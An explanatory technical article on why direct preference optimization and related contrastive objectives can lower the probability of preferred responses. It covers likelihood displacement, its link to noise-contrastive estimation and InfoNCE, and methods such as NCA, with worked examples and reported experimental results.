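# Why contrastive preference objectives can lower the probability of preferred responses

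## What does it mean for a preferred response to lose probability?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a method for fine-tuning a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example contains a prompt and two responses, one of which a person or another AI model judged better. Training widens the gap between the probabilities the model assigns to the preferred and rejected responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) proposed the method as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first fits a separate model of human preferences and then trains the language model against it. DPO and its many later variants are called contrastive preference objectives because each scores a model on the contrast between two responses.

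In many runs of such training, both the preferred and the rejected response become less likely, and the gap between them grows only because the rejected one falls faster. The loss goes down and the model separates the two responses better than before, even though it has become less likely to write the one the annotators picked. One would expect the preferred response to become more likely and the rejected one less likely, which is how the 2023 paper described the effect of an update.

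### The probability of a whole response

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position, a neural network turns the text so far into a vector of numbers, called the hidden embedding, and a matrix converts that vector into one score for every token. The softmax function then exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives next-token probabilities that are positive and add up to one.

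The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, the paper that gave the effect its usual name, write this as

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{|y|}\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x,\,y_{<k}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $y_{<k}$ the part of the response before token $k$, and $\theta$ the model's parameters. The symbol $\pi$ stands for "policy", a term from reinforcement learning for the model seen as a probability distribution over responses.

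A product of many numbers below one soon becomes tiny. If each of 20 tokens has a probability of 0.135, the whole response has a probability of about 4 in a billion billion. Researchers therefore work with natural logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Each token here contributes about −2, so the response has a log-probability of about −40. Log-probabilities are never above zero, and values closer to zero mean more likely text. Ratios of probabilities become differences of log-probabilities, so a difference of 1 is a factor of about 2.7 and a difference of 10 is a factor of about 22,000.

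A preferred response loses probability when the model assigns the same text a lower probability after training than before. A low probability alone doesn't show a loss, because any answer of several hundred words is one of an enormous number of possible answers, and longer responses nearly always have lower log-probabilities than shorter ones. The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to one, so any probability the preferred response loses goes to other responses.

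### Fine-tuning on examples and on pairs

Preference training usually follows an earlier stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model trains on example responses. The SFT loss, as Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, write it, is the average negative log-probability of the examples:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

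This loss falls only when the average log-probability of the examples rises. A frozen copy of the resulting model normally becomes the reference model, the fixed baseline for measuring change during preference training. When a preference dataset has no suitable SFT model, Rafailov and colleagues make one by first fine-tuning on the dataset's preferred responses.

A preference pair adds a second response to the example. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation of a widely used training library, illustrates the format with the prompt "The sky is", the preferred continuation "blue" and the rejected continuation "green". Real pairs are less clear-cut. In UltraFeedback, a large public dataset, several language models answer the same prompt and GPT-4 judges the answers. Yang and colleagues quote a pair from it in which "Dan, the protagonist, got a coke out of the cooler" is preferred to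 "Dan got coke out of the cooler". In another, both responses are "Female." The two responses in a pair may come from the model about to be trained (on-policy data) or from elsewhere (off-policy data).

### From preferences to the DPO loss

The derivation of DPO begins with the older procedure, RLHF. RLHF assumes that a reward function $r(x,y)$ gives every response a numerical score, and that these scores govern human choices through the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Under that model the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

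$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}=\sigma(r_1-r_2),$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards of the two responses and $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a coin toss. A lead of one point gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Only the difference counts: five extra points for both responses change nothing.

RLHF fits such a reward function to the comparisons. It then looks for the policy that earns the highest expected reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

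$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and $\beta$ sets its weight. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward function is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing into a handful of high-scoring answers.

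This problem has an exact solution, which earlier work had already found. Writing out the KL term and dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into

$$\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\right].$$

Now define a new distribution, which multiplies the reference probability of each response by the exponential of its reward over $\beta$ and then rescales so that everything sums to one:

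$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Written in terms of $\pi^*$, the quantity to minimise is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the first reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy. With $\beta=0.1$, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds relative to any other response by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

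The formula is of little direct use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response to the prompt. The new step in DPO was to solve it for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same term $\beta\log Z(x)$, and subtraction removes it. What remains is a formula for human preferences that contains only the policy and the reference model. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, and choosing the parameters that make the recorded preferences most probable gives the DPO loss. For a single pair it is

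$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta_\theta(y^+)-\beta\,\Delta_\theta(y^-)\big),\qquad \Delta_\theta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x),$$

and training minimises the average over all pairs. Here $y^+$ is the preferred response, $y^-$ the rejected one, and $\Delta_\theta(y)$ the change in a response's log-probability relative to the reference model. Training needs no separate reward model and draws no samples from the policy. Unlike the SFT loss, which is absolute, this loss is relative: it depends on the difference between two terms and not on the height of either.

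### Implicit reward and margin

Each of the two terms inside the loss has a name of its own. The implicit reward of a response is

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are normally identical, so the implicit reward of every response is zero. Later, a response's implicit reward is positive if the policy gives it more probability than the reference model does, and negative if the policy gives it less.

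The margin is the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. For DPO one also subtracts the same difference under the reference model. That correction is a constant for each pair, so the plain margin and the reference-relative margin grow by exactly the same amount. (For the "Female." pair, both are zero whatever the model does.)

Suppose a model initially assigns a log-probability of −40 to the preferred response and −42 to the rejected response, and training changes these to −50 and −70. The plain margin grows from 2 to 20, and the reference-relative margin from 0 to 18. With $\beta=0.1$, the DPO loss on this pair falls from 0.69 to 0.15, and the probability that the fitted preference model assigns to the human's choice rises from 50% to 86%. Yet the preferred response loses 10 units of log-probability, which makes it about 22,000 times less likely than before.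 Its implicit reward is −1.0, compared with −2.8 for the rejected response.

The 22,000-fold drop can come from small changes in the probability of each token. If the preferred response is 20 tokens long, the typical probability of each token has fallen from 13.5% to 8.2%, and these changes multiply across the sequence. A model can also express the same content in many wordings, so the probability of one wording is an imperfect guide to how often the model gives that answer.

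### The definition of likelihood displacement

Razin and colleagues state their definition for any loss of the form

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)}\Big[\ell\big(\ln\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)-\ln\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

where $\ell$ is a convex, differentiable function that decreases around the starting point of training. The reference model enters only as a constant inside $\ell$, which may differ from pair to pair. DPO fits this form, as do several of its relatives. Let $\theta_{\mathrm{init}}$ and $\theta_{\mathrm{fin}}$ be the parameters before and after preference training on a dataset $\mathcal{D}$. Likelihood displacement has occurred if the loss fell, $\mathcal{L}(\theta_{\mathrm{fin}})<\mathcal{L}(\theta_{\mathrm{init}})$, and the average log-probability of the preferred responses fell as well:

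$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y^+,y^-)\in\mathcal{D}}\ln\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{fin}}}(y^+\mid x)\;<\;\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y^+,y^-)\in\mathcal{D}}\ln\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{init}}}(y^+\mid x).$$

For a single pair in the dataset, the corresponding condition is $\ln\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{fin}}}(y^+\mid x)<\ln\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{init}}}(y^+\mid x)$.

The first condition excludes failed runs, such as one in which the model forgot everything and its loss went up. The baseline is the model at the start of preference training, so a response whose log-probability was −60 before SFT, −40 after it and −50 after DPO counts as displaced, even though it is still far more likely than before SFT. The dataset version compares averages, so it can hold while many individual preferred responses gain probability. The definition covers harmless and harmful cases alike. Razin and colleagues call displacement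 benign when the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic when they are much worse.

Usage varies a little. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) uses "probability displacement" for a tendency of DPO to drive the probabilities of both responses to zero, which is a stronger claim than a fall in the average.

### Three ways for a margin to grow

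A larger margin is compatible with quite different movements of the two responses. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, sort them into three pathways. Both responses can gain probability, with the preferred one gaining faster. Both can lose it, with the preferred one losing more slowly. Or the rejected response can fall while the preferred one holds its level or rises. Starting from the same pair as before, each can end at the same margin:

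| | Preferred response | Rejected response | Plain margin | DPO loss (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −40 | −42 | 2 | 0.69 |
| Both rise | −20 | −40 | 20 | 0.15 |
| Both fall | −50 | −70 | 20 | 0.15 |
| Only the rejected one falls | −40 | −60 | 20 | 0.15 |

The last column is identical for all three outcomes, so a training run's loss curve doesn't show which one occurred. The log-probability of the preferred response differs by 30 units between the first and second outcomes, which is a factor of about ten trillion in probability. Chen and colleagues regard the third pathway as the natural aim for a model that has already been through SFT, because it removes the bad response and keeps the good one, but they add that it is not always best.

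### First reports and training logs

The effect drew wide attention in 2024. Later papers credit Pal and colleagues (2024) with an early observation of it, and three more reports followed that April.

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, to summarise Reddit posts. When they ran SFT before DPO, the implicit rewards of both the preferred and the rejected summaries fell while the margin between them grew. When they skipped SFT, the average implicit reward showed no clear trend, and the implicit reward of the preferred summaries stayed above zero.

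Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, saw the same fall with a much larger model and a different kind of task. They had Llama-2-70B-chat write 30 solutions to each of several thousand grade-school math problems, and paired correct solutions with incorrect ones. Under standard DPO, the log-probability of the correct solutions fell during training, and fell more when training started from a model already fine-tuned on them. The margin kept growing. The model's accuracy on test problems also rose, from 55.6% to 61.8%, so preferred responses can lose probability even as a model gets better at the task.

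The third report shows that the fall is common but not universal. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, tracked the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected responses on held-out pairs. With a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and the AlpacaFarm dataset, DPO lowered both. With the larger Mistral-7B and UltraFeedback, it raised the log-probability of preferred responses and lowered that of rejected ones, which matches the method's description. The two runs differ in model, data and starting point, so comparing them does not show which of these caused the different results. When Tajwar and colleagues fine-tuned on the preferred responses alone, both log-probabilities rose in both settings, with hardly any margin between them.

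Later papers have reported the same effect. Yang and colleagues compared Llama 3-8B before and after DPO and found that the average log-probability of both responses also fell on test pairs from UltraFeedback, so the effect is not limited to training pairs. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes both responses losing probability in Pythia-410M after the switch from SFT to DPO, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* lists eleven papers that discuss the phenomenon. Theorists now treat it as a known possibility. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), for example, notes in passing that both responses may lose probability even when their ratio moves in the preferred direction.

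Anyone who trains a model with DPO can check the logs for this effect. The Hugging Face library records the average implicit rewards of the two responses as "rewards/chosen" and "rewards/rejected", their difference as "rewards/margins", and the share of pairs with a positive difference as "rewards/accuracies". In the example of −50 and −70, these would be −1.0, −2.8, 1.8 and 1. The margin and accuracy look excellent, but a negative value of "rewards/chosen" means that the preferred responses have, on average, become less likely than under the reference model. If the reference model is not the model from which training started, the sign no longer matches the formal definition, and one has to compare the raw log-probabilities, which the library records as "logps/chosen" and "logps/rejected". These are noisier from batch to batch because they vary with the length of the responses. According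 to the library's documentation, DPO typically widens the margin by suppressing the rejected response rather than by raising the preferred one.

Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, published a log that shows the pattern in its plainest form. They trained GPT-2 Medium, a model with 355 million parameters, on 100 pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgements about helpful and harmless replies, and recorded the average log-probabilities along the way:

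| Epoch | Preferred responses | Rejected responses | Plain margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

Between the first and last rows, the preferred responses lost 61 units, about a third of the 178 that the rejected ones lost. A thousand passes over a hundred pairs is far more repetition than in a normal run (the same paper's 7- and 8-billion-parameter models were trained for three passes), so the size of these drops is a poor guide to ordinary practice. But more than half of the preferred responses' decline had already happened by epoch 100, and they did not regain any of it at any recorded point, while the margin, which the training objective rewards, grew elevenfold.

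## What does noise-contrastive estimation say about the level of a probability?

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between two log-probabilities, so the loss alone does not determine how high or low they are. Statisticians had studied the distinction between gaps and levels before DPO, in work on noise-contrastive estimation (NCE), which fits a probability model by training a classifier to tell real data from artificial noise. Gutmann and Hyvärinen proposed the method in *Noise-contrastive estimation* (2010) and set out its theory in *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics* (2012). Their version learns the level of a probability, but a later variant called InfoNCE, whose form DPO shares, learns only gaps.

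### Learning a probability from a classifier

Many statistical models are unnormalised: they give each possible outcome a positive weight, but the weights need not add up to one. Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights over all outcomes, called the normalising constant, gives a probability distribution. When the outcomes are images or texts, that sum has far too many terms to compute.

Gutmann and Hyvärinen treat the constant as one more parameter to learn. Their model is

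$$\ln p_m(u)=\ln p_m^0(u;\psi)+c,$$

where $u$ is an outcome, $p_m^0$ the unnormalised model, $\psi$ the parameters that set its shape, and $c$ a number that moves every log-probability up or down together. The correct $c$ is minus the logarithm of the normalising constant. In his lecture slides, Gutmann, in *NCE and its Generalizations*, uses the bell curve $e^{c}\,e^{-\psi u^2/2}$ as an illustration. With $\psi=1$ the correct $c$ is about −0.92, and any other value gives a curve of the right shape and the wrong height.

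Maximum likelihood, the standard way of fitting a model, cannot estimate $c$ because it maximizes the probability of the observed data, and increasing $c$ raises that probability without limit.

NCE adds a second sample, drawn from a noise distribution $p_n$ whose value one can compute exactly at every point. Suppose there are $\nu$ noise points for each data point. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a point $u$ came from the data is then

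$$h(u)=\frac{p_m(u)}{p_m(u)+\nu\,p_n(u)}.$$

The NCE loss is the cost of wrong labels under this classifier:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{data}}\big[\ln h(x)\big]-\nu\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{noise}}\big[\ln(1-h(y))\big].$$

A larger $c$ now pushes $h$ towards one everywhere, which lowers the loss on data points but raises it on noise points.

Suppose a model has the right shape but assigns every point $k$ times the correct probability. If the noise has the same distribution as the data, with one noise point per data point, then $h=k/(k+1)$ everywhere. The loss is 1.39 at $k=1$ and 1.67 at both $k=3$ and $k=1/3$. It is lowest at the correct level, even though no classifier could separate the two samples. Maximum likelihood would favour $k=3$ over $k=1$, because the log-likelihood is 1.1 higher per data point.

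At each point $u$, with true data density $p_d(u)$, the expected loss is lowest when $h(u)=p_d(u)/(p_d(u)+\nu p_n(u))$, which happens exactly when $p_m(u)=p_d(u)$. The model's probabilities therefore add up to one at the solution without a normalization constraint. The noise distribution fixes their level because its own density is known everywhere.

Noise-contrastive estimation works only where noise can occur. In Gutmann and Hyvärinen's example, the data lie on the positive half of a line and the noise on the negative half, so one can learn nothing about the data's density by comparing them. They recommend using as many noise points as computing resources allow, and noise that resembles the data, because a classifier can separate very different samples without learning much of the data's structure. If the model is normalised and the noise has the same distribution as the data, the estimator's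 variance is twice the lowest achievable with one noise point per data point, and 1.1 times the lowest with ten.

### InfoNCE and the constant that cancels

InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals introduced in 2018, turns the yes-or-no question into multiple choice. One true sample $y_1$ stands among $K$ candidates, and the rest are noise. Each candidate has a score $s(x,y)$, where $x$ is the context or prompt, and the loss is

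$$-\log\frac{e^{s(x,y_1)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{s(x,y_k)}}.$$

Adding a constant $C$ to every score for the same prompt multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by $e^{C}$, so the loss stays the same. If the true sample's score is listed first, scores of 2, 0 and −1 give it a probability of 84% and a loss of 0.17, and so do scores of −98, −100 and −101. In the binary form, with one noise point per data point and scores that stand for $\ln(p_m/p_n)$, a score of −98 for a true sample would give a loss of 98.

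*Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models* (Ma and Collins, 2018) shows that, for conditional models, the multiple-choice form is consistent under weaker assumptions than the binary form. An estimation method is consistent if its answer converges to the truth as the data grow. A conditional model, such as a language model, has a separate normalising constant $Z(x)$ for every context $x$. The multiple-choice form, which the paper calls the ranking form, is consistent with any number of noise samples, provided that some setting of the parameters reproduces the true distribution. The binary form also needs $Z(x)$ to be the same for every context, or scores flexible enough to absorb the differences. This is hard to satisfy for a language model, because the number of contexts grows exponentially with their length.

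Their counterexample has two contexts and two labels. One parameter sets the weight of label $y_1$ in context $x_1$, and another sets the remaining three weights. The true values are 1 and 3, so the weights add up to 4 in the first context and 6 in the second, and the true probability of $y_1$ in the first context is 0.25. With uniform noise and unlimited data, the binary form gives 0.30 instead. The shared parameter has to represent probabilities of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.5, and it is estimated as their average, 0.583. The ranking form avoids the error because it depends only on the ratios within each context.

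Ignoring the level does no harm here. Ma and Collins show that two sets of scores give the same multiple-choice probabilities exactly when they differ by a function $c(x)$ of the context. Such scores also define the same conditional distribution, because dividing by the sum over all labels at the end removes any common shift. Their noise distribution also gives every label a positive probability, so training eventually compares all of them.

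In practice, controlling the level still helped. Ma and Collins trained small recurrent language models on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of news text, and measured perplexity, where lower is better. The smallest model reached 111.5 with maximum likelihood, and with 1,600 noise samples it reached 110.6 with the ranking form and 104.8 with the binary form. They took this to mean that the network was flexible enough to keep $Z(x)$ roughly constant. When they added a penalty that pushed $\log Z(x)$ towards zero, maximum likelihood and the ranking form both improved to 105.4.

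### DPO as multiple choice with two candidates

Chen, He and colleagues (2024) adapt both forms to preference training in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*. They assume a reward $r(x,y)$ for each response and aim at the same optimal policy as RLHF, $\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}$, where the temperature $\alpha$ corresponds to the KL weight.

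Their first method, InfoNCA (the A stands for alignment), starts from an imagined test. Someone draws one response from $\pi^*$ and $K-1$ responses from the reference model, shuffles them, and asks which one came from $\pi^*$. By Bayes' rule, the probability for candidate $i$ is proportional to $\pi^*(y_i\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x)$. The normalising constant of $\pi^*$ is common to all candidates and cancels, which leaves a softmax of the rewards. The trained policy gives its own answer to the same test, with its implicit reward $\hat r_i$ in place of $r_i/\alpha$. InfoNCA minimises the cross-entropy between the two answers:

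$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{InfoNCA}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}w_i\,\log\frac{e^{\hat r_i}}{\sum_k e^{\hat r_k}},\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_k e^{r_k/\alpha}}.$$

The weight $w_i$ is a soft label. If two responses have rewards of 8 and 7, a temperature of 1 gives them labels of 0.73 and 0.27, and a temperature of 0.1 gives the better one 0.99995. As $\alpha$ goes to zero, the best response receives the whole label. With $K=2$, the loss then becomes

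$$-\log\frac{e^{\hat r^+}}{e^{\hat r^+}+e^{\hat r^-}}=-\log\sigma(\hat r^+-\hat r^-),$$

where $\hat r^+$ and $\hat r^-$ are the implicit rewards of the preferred and the rejected response. This is the DPO loss, here without the Bradley-Terry model of human choice from which Rafailov and colleagues derived it.

With unlimited data and a fully flexible model, the loss reaches its minimum when $\hat r(x,y)=r(x,y)/\alpha+C(x)$, where $C(x)$ is any function of the prompt. This free term can lower every implicit reward at once, and Chen, He and colleagues suspected that it explains the falling probabilities.

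### NCA scores each response on its own

Their second method, NCA, adapts the binary form. The imagined test now involves a single response, drawn with equal chance from $\pi^*$ or from the reference model, and the task is to name its source. If $\hat r$ is the log-ratio between policy and reference, the policy's answer is $\sigma(\hat r)$, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NCA}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big(w_i\log\sigma(\hat r_i)+\frac1K\log\sigma(-\hat r_i)\Big),$$

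where the $w_i$ are the same soft labels as in InfoNCA. Each response has a term that pushes its implicit reward up, with a weight that depends on its quality, and a term that pushes it down with weight $1/K$. At the start of training, when all implicit rewards are zero, the balance of the two weights decides the direction. For a single preference pair with $\alpha$ near zero, the preferred response has weights of 1 and ½, so the net push is upwards. The rejected response has weights of 0 and ½. The pairwise loss is

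$$-\log\sigma(\hat r^+)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-\hat r^+)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-\hat r^-).$$

No term contains the difference $\hat r^+-\hat r^-$, so a fall in the preferred response's implicit reward below zero always raises the loss, whatever the rejected response's reward. Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, note that the two terms for the preferred response balance at $\hat r^+=\log 2$, where the upward push on its reward stops. With $\beta=0.1$, that is a rise of 6.9 in log-probability.

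In the ideal solution, $\hat r(x,y)$ equals $r(x,y)/\alpha$ minus the logarithm of the average of $e^{r/\alpha}$ over the reference model's responses, with no free term. The implicit reward of the best response cannot be negative in this solution, because the largest value of $e^{r/\alpha}$ is never below its average.

The derivation requires $\beta=1$, because $\hat r$ is the plain log-ratio needed for the binary test only at that value. Chen, He and colleagues trained with $\beta$ values such as 0.01 and 0.1. With these values, NCA still keeps each response's probability near a level specific to that response, but that level no longer follows from the NCE argument.

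### Two policies with the same DPO loss

A small example with $\beta=1$ shows the difference. For some prompt, the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.3, the rejected response 0.2, and all other responses together 0.5.

| | Preferred | Rejected | Everything else | DPO loss | Pairwise NCA loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
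| Policy A | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.061 | 1.01 |
| Policy B | 0.024 | 0.001 | 0.975 | 0.061 | 2.64 |

Policy A multiplies the preferred response's probability by 1.6 and the rejected one's by 0.1. Policy B multiplies them by 0.08 and 0.005. In both cases the first factor is 16 times the second, so the DPO loss is $\log(1+1/16)$, or 0.061. Yet policy A generates the preferred response about half the time, and policy B generates it about once in 42 attempts.

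The NCA loss clearly separates the two policies. Policy A has a lower loss than the reference model, close to the lowest possible value of 0.95. Policy B ends with a higher loss than the reference model had before training. Of Policy B's loss of 2.64, 2.60 comes from the term $-\log\sigma(\hat r^+)$, which penalizes making the preferred response less likely.

### What normalisation settles

The parallel with InfoNCE is limited because InfoNCE scores can be any numbers, while a language model's probabilities for a given prompt must add up to one. Adding 1 to the log-probability of every response would make the probabilities add up to about 2.7, so $C(x)$ cannot be chosen freely over the full set of responses. If training compared every response with every other, the gaps between log-probabilities would determine the entire distribution, including the level of each probability. In that ideal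 case, InfoNCA and NCA lead to the same policy $\pi^*$.

The loss doesn't determine the level of the two probabilities in a pair. A typical dataset has one pair for each prompt, so the loss for that prompt includes the probabilities of only two of an enormous number of possible responses. In the example, both policies favour the preferred response over the rejected one by 24 to 1. With that ratio fixed, the preferred response can have any probability from just above zero to 0.96, and the DPO loss is still 0.061. The remaining probability belongs to responses that aren't in the loss. Adding more candidates covers more of the possible responses but still leaves the level undetermined, because the loss for $K$ responses doesn't change when all $K$ of them gain or lose the same amount of log-probability.

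Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, offer a derivation that makes the missing responses visible. They start from a full likelihood for the preferred response, under a model that multiplies the probability of each response in a sampling distribution $\mu$ by $e^{\hat r}$. The loss is

$$-\hat r(x,y^+)+\log Z_\theta(x),\qquad Z_\theta(x)=\sum_y\mu(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)}.$$

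The sum $Z_\theta(x)$ runs over all responses, so it is estimated from a sample containing the preferred response and one or more rejected ones. With a single rejected response, this gives the DPO loss. On this reading, DPO uses the rejected response as a sample point to estimate a normalising constant.

If $\beta=1$ and $\mu$ is the reference model, then $Z_\theta(x)$ is exactly 1 for every policy, because the policy's probabilities add up to one. The full loss is then the SFT loss on the preferred response, up to a constant, which is −0.47 for policy A above and 2.53 for policy B. DPO replaces the true value of 1 with the average of two probability ratios. This average is 0.85 for A but only 0.04 for B, because nearly all of B's probability lies outside the sample. The logarithm of this underestimate lowers B's loss by 3.0 relative to A's, exactly the amount by which B's full loss exceeds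 A's.

NCE needs noise from a known distribution, and both InfoNCA and NCA assume that the candidates come from the reference model. Off-policy pairs, such as those in UltraFeedback, break that assumption. *Sequence-level Large Language Model Training with Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that any reasonable language model can already tell real text from noise, so its method, unlike NCE, trains the model to tell them apart better than a reference model does. DPO likewise measures its margin relative to a reference model.

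The likelihood view also suggests which rejected responses to use. Chen, Liu and colleagues borrow contrastive divergence, a technique from 2002 that estimates the gradient of a normalising constant with samples the model itself rates as likely. Their method, MC-PO, takes several candidates for each prompt and samples the rejected response with probability proportional to $e^{\hat r}$, so it most often picks responses that the current policy favours. On a Llama 3.1 8B model, MC-PO won 35.8% of comparisons with GPT-4 on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, against 33.7% for DPO with randomly chosen rejections. Choosing rejections this way gives a better estimate of the constant, but the loss still has the relative form.

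Their results also qualify the old advice to use noise that resembles the data. When they made each rejected response by swapping two tokens of the preferred one, the model trained with DPO won 1.1% of comparisons. It won 23.6% when they drew each rejected response at random from a set containing the swapped copy and other candidates.

### The experiments of 2024

Chen, He and colleagues found that the log-probability of preferred responses fell during training with DPO and InfoNCA and rose with NCA, as the difference between the losses would suggest. This held for both preference pairs and numerical ratings. They then tested whether the models became better at their tasks.

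The largest differences appeared on UltraInteract, a dataset of preference pairs for complex reasoning. They trained two open models from the company Mistral, one with 7 billion parameters and a larger one known as 8×7B, and averaged the scores on eight tests of reasoning, programming and mathematics:

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After NCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 24.5 | 25.5 | 35.7 |
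| Mixtral 8×7B | 56.3 | 50.1 | 57.9 |

For the 7B model, about 86% of NCA's total gain over SFT came from two sets of simple word problems, SVAMP (26.9 to 65.3) and ASDiv (35.8 to 74.3). NCA slightly lowered the model's score on the programming test HumanEval, while DPO raised it. The main result for the larger model is that DPO lowered its scores, from 61.0 to 47.6 on HumanEval and from 85.9 to 67.3 on SVAMP. NCA improved both a little.

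Chen, He and colleagues hypothesize that the difference comes from the level of the preferred responses' probability. In mathematics the preferred response is often a correct solution, so a model that becomes less likely to write it may lose something valuable. The experiment cannot confirm this hypothesis, because the two losses also weight individual pairs differently, and the same $\beta$ need not produce updates of the same strength in both.

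An example from the paper illustrates higher fidelity to the preferred responses. The prompt asks for $X$ in $X^2+3=12$, and the preferred response works through the algebra to get ±3. The model trained with NCA reproduced those steps and both solutions, while the model trained with DPO answered that $X$ is 3.

For general conversation, however, InfoNCA did better than NCA, even though it leaves the level of a probability as unconstrained as DPO does. A 7B model trained on UltraFeedback, which has four rated responses for each prompt, scored 7.34 out of 10 on the chat benchmark MT-Bench after DPO, 7.52 after NCA and 7.63 after InfoNCA. NCA and InfoNCA used all four responses while DPO used two, which explains at least part of their lead over DPO. Chen, He and colleagues recommend NCA for mathematics and programming, where good responses are rare and worth imitating closely, and consider DPO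 a better fit for tasks such as summarising or role-play.

In InfoNCA and NCA, the reference model is the noise distribution, the known density against which the classifier measures everything else. Removing it from the implicit reward, leaving only $\beta\log\pi_\theta$, lowered the MT-Bench score from 7.63 to 4.65 for InfoNCA and from 7.52 to 5.82 for NCA. NCA scores responses one at a time, but this did not make up for the missing reference model.

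### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later comparisons support the split between tasks. Chen, Liu and colleagues included NCA as a baseline for three models on two chat benchmarks, and it scored below DPO in all six cases. With Llama 3.1 8B, for example, NCA won 20.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, while DPO won 33.7%. A loss that keeps preferred responses likely can therefore produce a clearly weaker chat model than DPO does.

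Other researchers have derived losses that score each response separately from density-ratio estimation, which means learning the ratio between two distributions from samples of each. NCE is one way to do this, since its classifier learns the ratio of data to noise. Chen, Wu and colleagues list several such losses from 2025, including DIL, DDRO and BPO. One version of DIL has the same gradient as an ordinary NCE classifier that labels preferred responses as data and rejected responses as noise. With $\beta=1$, its loss for a pair is $-\log\sigma(\hat r^+)-\log\sigma(-\hat r^-)$, which is 0.58 for policy A and 2.61 for policy B. In Chen, Wu and colleagues' runs, these losses often lowered the probability of the rejected response without lowering that of the preferred one much.

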